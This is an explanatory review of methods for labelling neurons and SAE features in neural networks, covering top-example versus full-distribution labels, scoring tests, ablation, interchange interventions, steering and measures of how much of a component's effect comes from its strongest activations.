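Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on top examples would have hidden the weakness of labels made from top examples. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports such a test. Each neuron got one label from five of its top twenty samples and another from five samples chosen at random from all 23,000 image-text pairs. Both labels were then tested on five other samples from the same top twenty. For neurons that respond to text, labels from top samples scored 0.240 and labels from random samples 0.149. This shows that top examples are a good guide to other top examples, but it is little evidence about typical activations, which were missing from the test and may have been rare in the random samples too.

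The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two labels. As the previous section showed, the correlation between predicted and actual activations for the invented component is 0.88 with the label "bridges" and only 0.05 with "travel writing". In a test like detection, which uses equal numbers of active and inactive tokens from across the dataset, "travel writing" is right on 90% of the active tokens and 99% of the inactive ones, averaging 95%. "Bridges" is right on 10% of the active tokens and nearly all the inactive ones, averaging 55%.

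The score of 95% overstates how well "travel writing" fits, since the component is inactive on nine in ten tokens of travel writing. Those tokens barely affect the score because they make up less than 1% of all inactive tokens, so a random sample of 100 inactive tokens would contain about one. EleutherAI also argues that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of a label's precision. A better test would include many tokens of travel writing on which the component is inactive.

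Bills and colleagues at OpenAI added top excerpts to their random ones because the random ones contained too little activity to predict. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that the combined test tends to accept labels that are too broad. The top excerpts supply strong activations, but not text on which a label wrongly predicts them, so a label is penalised less for predicting activity in the wrong places than for missing real activity. The combined scores were still low. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL.

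Mixing top and random excerpts also lets someone get part of the score without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that OpenAI's test files for 400 neurons list the five top excerpts first. A rule that used only the order of the excerpts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels.

Chen found a similar flaw in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The inactive texts had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive texts, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts. Language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is less impressive when counting marks scores higher.

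Labels carry some information even when the test removes these clues. On ordinary stretches of text, a scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score obtainable without the label.

Scores also depend on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the labelling and scoring of SAE features while changing one choice at a time. For simulation scores on the small language model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another, even though the average scores hardly changed. Paulo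 and colleagues' comparison averages over hundreds of features, so it should be fairly safe from this problem, but a high score for a single feature is much weaker evidence.

It is also unclear which test is best. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable and fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. But Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

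### A formula for each range of activations

If one phrase for everything is too broad, a researcher can write a separate label for each level of activation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, do this for image networks. Their method applies the overlap score of *Network Dissection* to the full range of activations, in three steps:

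1. Collect all of a unit's nonzero activations over the dataset and sort them into five groups of similar values, from weakest to strongest.
2. For each group, find the regions of the images where the activation falls within that range.
3. Search for the logical formula, made of up to three concepts joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, that overlaps best with those regions.

The number of possible formulas is enormous. An existing search method had to compute the exact overlap for about 40,000 formulas per unit, which took over an hour. La Rosa and colleagues first estimate an upper limit on each formula's score and skip those that can't be the best match. This reduces the number of exact computations to about 130 and the time to under two minutes, which makes labelling five activation ranges practical.

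In the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, the formulas for the weakest activations were often unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose activations carry no learned concepts, and got similar formulas at every activation level. They concluded that the search returns such formulas when it finds nothing specific. In the trained network, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second-weakest had them, but almost none of the three strongest did.

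This result partly supports labelling by top examples, since the weakest activations in this network usually had no recognisable concept. But the middle ranges had concepts too, often different from those at the top. One neuron responded to streets at several activation levels, in more specific settings as the activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels.

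La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Earlier work based only on the strongest activations had found 31%. The judgement is subjective, as they acknowledge, and five formulas give more chances for a mismatch than one. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many components are less simple than their top examples make them look.

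The method's overlap scores averaged 0.15 over the five activation ranges, compared with 0.08 for a single formula fitted to the strongest activations. This higher average is mostly a result of the least informative labels. The range with the weakest activations scored 0.27, while the range with the strongest scored only 0.09. Broad colour formulas cover so much of each image that they overlap with almost anything widespread.

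Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts each are hard to understand, because the fifteen concepts interact in complicated ways. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gives the user more control over the detail. For one range of a neuron's activations in a network trained on birds, its method can produce a formula about whole birds, including their species and colours, another about parts of birds, and a third that combines the two.

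### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative, Linear Explanations, describes all of a neuron's activations with one sum. The predicted activation on an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image and $w_i$ is that concept's weight. The probabilities come either from labels that the images already have or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

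A computer first assigns a weight to every concept in the list, choosing weights that minimise the squared difference between the predicted and real activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step, it tests the ten concepts with the largest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when the sum has ten concepts or adding another makes too little difference.

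Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, shows what the method can add. The sum for this neuron starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. It responds most strongly to pictures of snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Older methods, which use only the strongest activations, gave it labels about snow and missed the dogs. Neuron 140, by contrast, responds to birds throughout its range, although the kinds of bird change with activation strength.

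Oikarinen and Weng tested the sums on held-out images, without favouring those with strong activations. For ResNet-50, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.38 for sums built with SigLIP and 0.29 for those built with image labels. CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods, reached 0.19. Some of the gain may come from allowing up to ten concepts instead of one phrase. Some may also come from the test, which used another version of SigLIP to judge which concepts were present, but the advantage persisted when Oikarinen and Weng used a different family of models as the judge.

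The sums are still far from complete descriptions of neurons. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's errors changed. The sums scored 0.07 on average and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.02, on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and using the neuron's average activation every time scores 0.

Fitting a sum to every activation doesn't guarantee that typical activations will appear in it. For the invented component, the best fit is

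$$s = 16 \times \text{bridges} + 0.1 \times \text{travel writing}$$

because the average activation is 16 over all 125 bridge names and 0.1 over all 9,000 tokens of travel writing. The bridge term alone accounts for 78% of the summed squares of the activations. Adding travel writing accounts for another 0.2%, so a search that stops when improvements become small would probably leave it out. The label would then be "bridges", just as if the researcher had looked only at the top examples. The fit minimises squared errors, and squared weights favour strong activations here as they did in the earlier calculation. The dogs in neuron 136 may have survived because ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the test, contains so many of them.

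### Several labels for different meanings

A component can also respond to unrelated things at the same level of activation, and dividing its activation range into bands won't separate them. Some recent methods take the text that activates the component and group it by meaning instead.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, have a language model draft a deliberately broad description of a neuron, break it into single conditions, and group those with similar meanings. The model then revises each group's label after seeing how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. Neurons averaged between two and three groups in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and about five in Llama-3.1-8B. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Each label has to predict activations only on its own group's text, so a good score doesn't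 mean that the labels together account for everything the neuron does.

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), collects 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a component, divides them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group from its twenty strongest excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

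To score a label, PRISM has a language model write text about the labelled concept and measures how often this text activates the component more than control text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues, where chance is 0.5. Having five attempts raises the score even when the labels are wrong, since the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons still scored 0.65. A neuron's own five labels also averaged 0.65, which suggests that one of them is usually good and the others often are not. On features from SAEs trained on Gemma, even the best of five scored only 0.54, slightly below a rival method that also uses the component's effects on the output.

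Neither NeuronScope nor PRISM is designed to cover the whole activation distribution. NeuronScope begins with the text that activates a neuron most strongly, and PRISM takes only the top 1% of excerpts by average activation. If a component is active in fewer than 1% of excerpts, PRISM's sample would include all of them, but if a neuron is active in a fifth of excerpts, the sample would include only the strongest twentieth of those. Dogs could be missing from all five labels for neuron 136.

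*Activation Pattern SVD*, a forum post, proposes using every activation by breaking down the full table of feature activations across texts into a smaller number of shared patterns, then labelling those patterns. The author had not tried it, and a commenter warned that each pattern might involve so many texts that nobody could interpret it.

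## The case for labelling by intervention

Labels from the top examples and labels from the whole activation distribution both describe inputs. Supporters of labelling by intervention think inputs are the wrong evidence. In their view, a component's meaning depends on how the model uses it, so a researcher has to change the component and see what happens to the output. The inputs that activate a component show only a correlation, and the model may not use whatever those inputs have in common.

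Templeton and colleagues applied this standard to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on many kinds of programming error in several languages. They pointed out that these examples show what the feature responds to but not whether it affects the model, so they ran separate experiments to find out.

### What activating inputs can miss

An SAE can learn features that the model doesn't use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE could learn one feature per colour and one per shape, but then two features would be active for every object. Because SAE training penalises feature activity, the SAE will learn one feature per combination instead. "Red square" would be a perfect input label for one of these, although nothing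 later in the model treats red squares as a category.

The data may also contain patterns that the model does not use. If a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a curve, the curve will show up in its activations even if the model processes the two numbers independently. A researcher who looked only at the activations might label the curve and wrongly conclude that the model had learned it.

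A feature's effects can also be easier to describe than the inputs that activate it. The "reputation" feature found by Paulo and colleagues is active where the next word is likely to be about reputation. An explainer model can describe the feature's outputs by identifying reputation as their shared topic, but describing its inputs would require much of the computation that the language model uses to predict the word.

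Labelling a component's effects may still require looking at its inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business and financial competition and makes words about war more likely. Neither fact alone explains the feature, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

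### Ablation

An ablation compares two runs of the model on the same input:

1. Run the model normally and record some measure of its output, such as the score it gives to the correct next word.
2. Run it again, replacing the component's activation with another value.
3. Subtract one measurement from the other.

Ablation can replace a component's activation with zero, with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with its activation on a different input (resample ablation). In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts for each test. The results varied a lot between prompts, so a single replacement would have been unreliable.

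The choice of replacement also affects what an ablation measures. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how language models judge statements as true or false. They paired each statement with one that has the opposite truth value but otherwise the same wording, and placed every possible replacement on a single scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement being tested. The result, $\lambda$, is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the component the activation it has on the partner statement.

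Suppose that a component has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Only setting this component to 5 shows what the model does without the component's information about truth. Setting it to zero gives it a lower value on the true statement than even the false statement would, and exaggerates the existing signal on the false statement. Zero is a more natural choice for SAE features, which are at zero on nearly all tokens, but it may still be unusual for the kind of text being tested.

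### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an activation from one input into another. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use it to test labels such as "years":

1. Choose a task that depends on the labelled concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on another version of the prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and save the component's activation.
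3. Run the model on the 2023 prompt, but insert the saved activation.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

The share of pairs that give the expected answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is more demanding than ablation because almost any damage to a model can stop it from answering 2024, but it will answer 2001 only if the inserted activation carries the right year. The inserted value is also one that the component takes in normal use, although it may never occur alongside the other activations in the 2023 prompt.

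*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal definition, in which the 2023 prompt is the base and the 2000 prompt is the source. The definition also covers copying several activations at once. For example, *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, shows how to copy three activations from "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of Spain is".

The result depends on where in the model the researcher copies activations and how much they copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) copied all of a layer's activations at the position where the model predicts the next token. In the first three layers, this never made the model give the source prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so 92% to 98% of the time in the larger models tested.

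Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour in the expected way. A neuron can therefore fail the test because the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons. In that case the label "years" might still describe what activates the neuron, but it would be wrong to say that the model stores the year there.

### Steering

Steering an SAE feature changes its activation from $f$ to a chosen value $c$. If the feature's decoder direction is $d$, this adds

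$$(c - f)\,d$$

to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment from the first section tested the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the label only by looking at text that activated the feature. When they forced the feature to ten times its maximum activation in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, the model talked about the bridge, as the label predicted.

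The experiments on the code error feature pushed it in both directions.

| Code in the prompt | Setting of the feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | An error message for an error that didn't exist |
| Contains a misspelt variable name | −5 times its maximum | The result that the code would have given without the mistake |
| The same mistake, followed by an extra Python prompt sign | −5 times its maximum | A corrected version of the code |

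The positive setting alone might have shown only that the feature makes error messages more likely. The negative setting suggests that the feature is more closely connected to how the model handles mistakes, because the model had to predict what the correct code would do. Templeton and colleagues caution that the correction in the last row depended on details of the prompt.

They also tested a feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. They set it to five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies its two inputs, then asked what the function returns for 1 and 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned a sum.

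These cases show that input labels can predict effects, but because the cases were chosen as examples, we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions succeed. A later section covers how well input labels and effects agree across larger samples.

### Labels from output words

Reading pages of steered text for every component would take too long. TokenChange, one of two faster methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, summarises a component's effect as a list of words:

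1. Run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, and record the score it gives every possible next token at every position.
2. Run the same prompts with the component held at a high value.
3. Average the change in each token's score over all positions and prompts.
4. Give an explainer model the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most, and ask for a label.

The other method, VocabProj, also produces a list of words but doesn't run the model on any text. It takes the component's direction $v_f$ and treats it as if it were the final state of the model:

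$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output, and $W_U$ is the table of weights that turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer model then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores in $w$.

VocabProj reads a component's weights without intervening on the model. It shows which words the component would make more likely if its contribution went straight to the output, but later layers can change or cancel that contribution. It works less well for components in early layers, which have more layers after them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal.

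Ahmad and colleagues show that a label read from a component's weights can be a poor description of what the component does. In four language models, they selected components whose weights strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so VocabProj could have given all of them a label about truth. When they intervened on these components, only one or two in each model reliably supported its true-or-false answers, and these accounted for more than half of the total effect. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

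Both methods take little computation. For one set of components in the smallest Gemma 2 model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that finding top examples takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange. Both methods can also label components with no known activating inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from the output words. These prompts activated 62% of the features in one part of Gemma 2 and 9% in another. They tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some of the successes may have been luck.

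Neither method suits components whose effects are hard to express as a list of words. For example, a component that tracks a word's position in a sentence may not make any particular words more likely.

### Scoring a label by its effects

A label for a component's effects needs a test of its own. Paulo and colleagues generate one text normally and one with the intervention, then measure how much more likely a scorer model finds the label after reading the altered text. Their intervention score is

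$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where $z$ is the label, $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a text that the model writes with the intervention, and $g$ is a text that it writes normally. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. If the scorer gives "invitations to visit" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the altered text and 1 in 100,000 after the normal one, that pair of texts contributes ln 100, or about 4.6. A label that fits both texts equally well contributes nothing, even if it describes them accurately.

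This score is easy to inflate by intervening more strongly. A component held at an extreme value may make the model repeat one phrase forever, and the scorer will have no trouble recognising a label for that phrase. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at the same strength, which they define as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

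The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the intervention moves the model's probabilities for the next token. For example, if the model normally gives two words a probability of 50% each, an intervention that changes this to 80% and 20% has a strength of 0.22, and one that changes it to 90% and 10% has a strength of 0.51.

Comparing components at equal activations would not be fair, because an activation of 20 might ruin the text when applied to one component and barely change it when applied to another. At equal strength, Paulo and colleagues found that features from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones, and that labels written for a feature scored higher than labels assigned at random. The score therefore depends on the features and labels, not just the size of the disturbance.

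Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a multiple-choice test. They steer a feature to strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, both positive and negative, on three open-ended prompts such as "I think", which gives twelve short texts. A judge model sees this set alongside two others of the same size, made by steering random features, and uses only the feature's label to pick the right one. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Doubling the strengths gave similar scores but more garbled text.

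### Settings that the model never reaches

The most striking steering results come from settings that never occur when the model runs normally, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. The negative settings of the code error feature are even less natural, because the SAE's encoder replaces negative values with zero.

We learn little about typical activations from such experiments. The invented component from the first section has an activation of 1 on travel writing and 20 on bridge names. If holding it at 200 makes the model write invitations to visit, we still don't know whether an activation of 1 makes an invitation slightly more likely or has no effect.

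Matching strengths by KL divergence doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose that holding a component at its natural maximum of 20 gives a KL divergence of only 0.01. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation, so reaching 0.25 would take about five times the activation, or 100. A component with a weak effect therefore has to be pushed much further outside its normal range than one with a strong effect.

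Extreme settings can also change what other components do. Ahmad and colleagues found a component in a Gemma model that normally lowers the score for the correct verdict by 2.1. As they pushed the model's main truth components further from their normal values, this component's contribution rose to +3.9. Someone who studied it only in the heavily altered model would conclude that it supports correct verdicts.

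The obvious remedy is to keep interventions within the values that a component normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues found that effects were much more predictable within that range. They measured how other components' contributions changed at doses of +1, 0 and −1, fitted a straight line to the results, and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the response's range. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the line no longer fitted. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that intervening on only one part of a component's range disturbs other concepts less than removing the whole component.

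Interventions within the normal range may have effects too small to notice in generated text. A researcher then has to compare probabilities over many inputs, and the result will be less vivid than when an intervention outside that range makes a model describe itself as a bridge.

### When an ablation shows too little

A component can matter and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it, most simply because another component duplicates it. If two components carry the same information and either one is enough, ablating one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would dismiss both.

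Other components may also respond to the ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the chosen word, then ablated the layer and measured the total change. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct contribution, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated the attention part of layer 18, which brings in information from earlier words, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before.

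*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after ablating much smaller parts of several models, on both ordinary text and specially chosen tasks. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every result.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a response to damage. In their experiments, many components, which they call counterweights, already oppose the main signal when the model runs normally. Suppose that a main component adds 10 to the correct answer's score and a counterweight, reacting to it, subtracts 4, for a total of 6. If a researcher removes the main component's signal, the counterweight's output also falls to zero. The total drops by 6, although the main component was contributing 10.

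Of the 81 testable components, 68 changed reliably in proportion to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The components were selected for their connection to words about truth, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

In this example, the ablation's result of 6 is correct if a developer wants to know how removing the component would affect the model, but the correct figure is 10 if a researcher wants to know how much the component itself pushes towards the answer. If an ablation has no effect, the model therefore doesn't need the component on those inputs, but the component may still contribute to the answer.

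Ablating several components together can reveal duplicates if the researcher knows which ones to group. In the models with two main truth components, Ahmad and colleagues found that making small changes to both at once affected the counterweights more than the sum of the two separate effects. When they changed only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

### When inputs respond in opposite directions

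Researchers usually report the average effect of an intervention. If an intervention raises a score by 3 on two-thirds of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is an increase of about 1.7, which does not show that the score fell on a third of the inputs.

Results like this are common for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers calculate from examples with and without a chosen behaviour rather than find with an SAE. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2. On average, the vectors increased the chosen behaviour whichever way they were calculated, but steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

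Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering often worked better when the desired answer was option A than when it was option B, or the reverse, even though they had balanced the options when they calculated the vectors. A direction labelled with the name of a behaviour might therefore partly mean "choose B".

An average effect can also hide inputs on which a component does nothing. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum post, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The average effect supported this, but the feature was involved only when the names came in one of the two orders.

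The post recommends reporting the variation between inputs as well as the average, and warns against dropping inputs until the results look consistent. It would also help to report how many inputs showed the opposite of the intended effect. Braun and colleagues found that some failures are predictable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between examples with and without the behaviour all pointed in a similar direction. If those differences point in many directions before steering, a single label for the steering direction is probably too simple.

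### Which causal claims generalise

An effect can also be consistent on one set of prompts and disappear on another. Tan and colleagues calculated steering vectors with one kind of prompt, then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average and fragile for several behaviours. The vectors transferred better when the model already behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, which is a problem for testing behaviours that the model rarely shows.

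Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disagreements about such results come from claiming more than an experiment can support. They distinguish three levels of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

| Level | Example | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | An activation predicts whether the model will refuse | That the model uses the activation to decide |
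| Intervention | Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On a particular prompt where the model gave a harmful answer, a certain change would have made it refuse | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Labels from activating text belong to the first level, even if they predict new activations well. Steering belongs to the second level. It shows that a researcher can control the model's behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally arises in the same way. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to loose terminology than to unreliable findings, since readers can take a verb such as "encodes" to mean either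 correlation or causation.

Their further claim that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without additional assumptions seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can run a model again on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't see how the same patient would have done without a drug. For this reason, McGrath et al. and Ahmad et al. both treat the network as a complete causal model. If ablating a component turns a harmful answer into a refusal while everything before that component stays the same, we know that the ablation caused the change on that prompt.

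Establishing that the label is right is much harder. A commenter on Apollo Research's post points out that changing a direction can affect the concepts a model uses even if the direction isn't itself one of those concepts. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, forcing the "red square" feature on would make later layers read both "red" and "square". The model would start describing red squares, and the label would pass the test even though the model handles colour and shape separately. To catch the mistake, a researcher would need to change colour and shape independently and see whether the later layers respond to each one alone.

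## How much of a component's effect comes from its strongest activations

Templeton and colleagues think a component's largest activations have the most impact on the model, which would make the top examples the right ones to describe in a label. If weak activations have more impact in total because they are so common, the label should describe them too. Researchers can test this by ablating the component on every input and adding up the effects at each level of activation.

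### Top Impact

Oikarinen and Weng did this for the channels of ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero, ran the network on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and recorded how the result changed. For channel $k$ and a photograph $x$ whose correct class is $y$, they define the channel's impact as

$$I_k(x,y) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x,y) - \Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}$ is positive if the network classifies the photograph correctly only with the channel, negative if it does so only without the channel, and zero otherwise. $\Delta L$ is the loss with the channel minus the loss without it. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Dividing $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}$ by the number of photographs the network gets right, and $\Delta L$ by the network's total loss, puts the two on a similar scale. A positive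 impact means the channel helps.

They then sort the photographs by the channel's average activation, from highest to lowest, and calculate the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{TI}_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in T_\beta} |I_k(x,y)|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x,y)|}$$

Here $D$ is the full set of photographs and $T_\beta$ is the fraction $\beta$ of them with the highest activations. They call this share Top Impact. If every photograph contributed equally to the effect, the top 2% would have a Top Impact of 2%.

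The last column of this table divides each share by the fraction of photographs it comes from.

| Photographs, by activation | Share of the total effect | Effect per photograph, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top half | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

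Oikarinen and Weng emphasise the middle column, where the 15 images that MILAN uses account for only 0.26% of an average channel's effect and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for only 1.5%. But the last column supports Templeton and colleagues' view. A photograph in the top 0.2% contributes 7.6 times as much to that effect as an average one, so the top photographs are a good choice for someone who can look at only 100.

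Neither column gives the share of the effect that a label covers, because a label can fit many more photographs than those a researcher drew it from. Neuron 140, described earlier, responds to birds throughout its range, so "birds" would cover far more of its effect than the top 100 photographs do. "Snow" would cover much less of neuron 136's effect, because that neuron responds to dogs at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng's test, which replaced real activations with predicted ones, comes closer to measuring coverage. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored near zero on it, so they seem to miss most of the effect.

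### Early and late layers

The layers differ greatly, which the average over all channels does not show. One can calculate from the published shares how much a photograph in each activation band matters compared with the average photograph for the same channels.

| Photographs, by activation | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.6 times | 10.0 times |
| 0.2% to 2% | 1.3 times | 6.4 times |
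| 2% to 10% | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% to 50% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Bottom half | 0.9 times | 0.3 times |

In the first layer, strong activations hardly matter more than weak ones. In the last group, a photograph in the top 0.2% matters about 32 times as much as one in the bottom half. Even there, the top 100 photographs account for only 2.0% of the effect, while the top 10% account for 39%.

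Part of the difference may arise because Oikarinen and Weng rank photographs by each channel's average activation over the whole image. Channels in the first layer respond to small patterns such as edges, which nearly every photograph contains, so a photograph with one very strong edge can rank below one with faint edges everywhere. Ranking positions within the images, as *Network Dissection* does, might show a larger role for strong activations in early layers.

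In the last group, effects seem to grow roughly in proportion to activation. Oikarinen and Weng show one channel from this group whose activations range from 4.59 to 7.84 for the top 0.1% of photographs, and from 1.13 to 2.88 for those between the top 1% and the top 10%. Activations are roughly three times as high in the first set, and the effect drops by a similar factor between the top 0.2% and the 2% to 10% band. This compares one channel with an average over many, but it fits the weighting by activation ($p = 1$) described earlier better than equal or squared weights.

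### How the measure affects the result

Top Impact counts helpful and harmful effects alike, which can inflate the share of weak activations. Suppose a channel raises the network's score by 1 on each of the 1,000 photographs that activate it most. On the other 49,000, it raises the score by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 the other half. These small changes cancel out, so all of the channel's net benefit comes from the top 2% of photographs. But Top Impact adds up the sizes of the changes, which total 1,000 for the top 2% and 4,900 for the rest, so the top 2% gets a share of only 17%. The actual figure is even lower, at 10.2%, so channels like this one could be common in ResNet-50.

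Ignoring the signs is reasonable because a net total, like the average effect of steering, can hide real effects in opposite directions. Reporting the totals both with and without signs would show how much of the effect of weak activations cancels out. If most of it does, there is probably no concept behind it for a label to name, although removing the channel would still change the network's answers.

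Setting a channel to zero can also exaggerate the importance of typical activations. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on nearly every photograph and 6 on a few. The constant 1 carries no information about the picture, and adjusting the next layer's constants could make up for its loss. Zeroing the channel removes 1 from most photographs and 6 from the few. Replacing it with its average removes almost nothing from most photographs and about 5 from the few, so nearly all of the effect would come from the strongest activations.

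The share also depends on which output is measured. For small changes in activation, the loss on a photograph changes roughly in proportion to the change, while KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities change, grows roughly with the square of that change. Squaring the average effect in each band for the last group of layers would raise the share of the top 10% from 39% to about 76%. This is only a rough estimate of the result for KL divergence, but two researchers could ablate the same channel on the same photographs and disagree about whether most of its effect comes from the top 10% because they used different measures.

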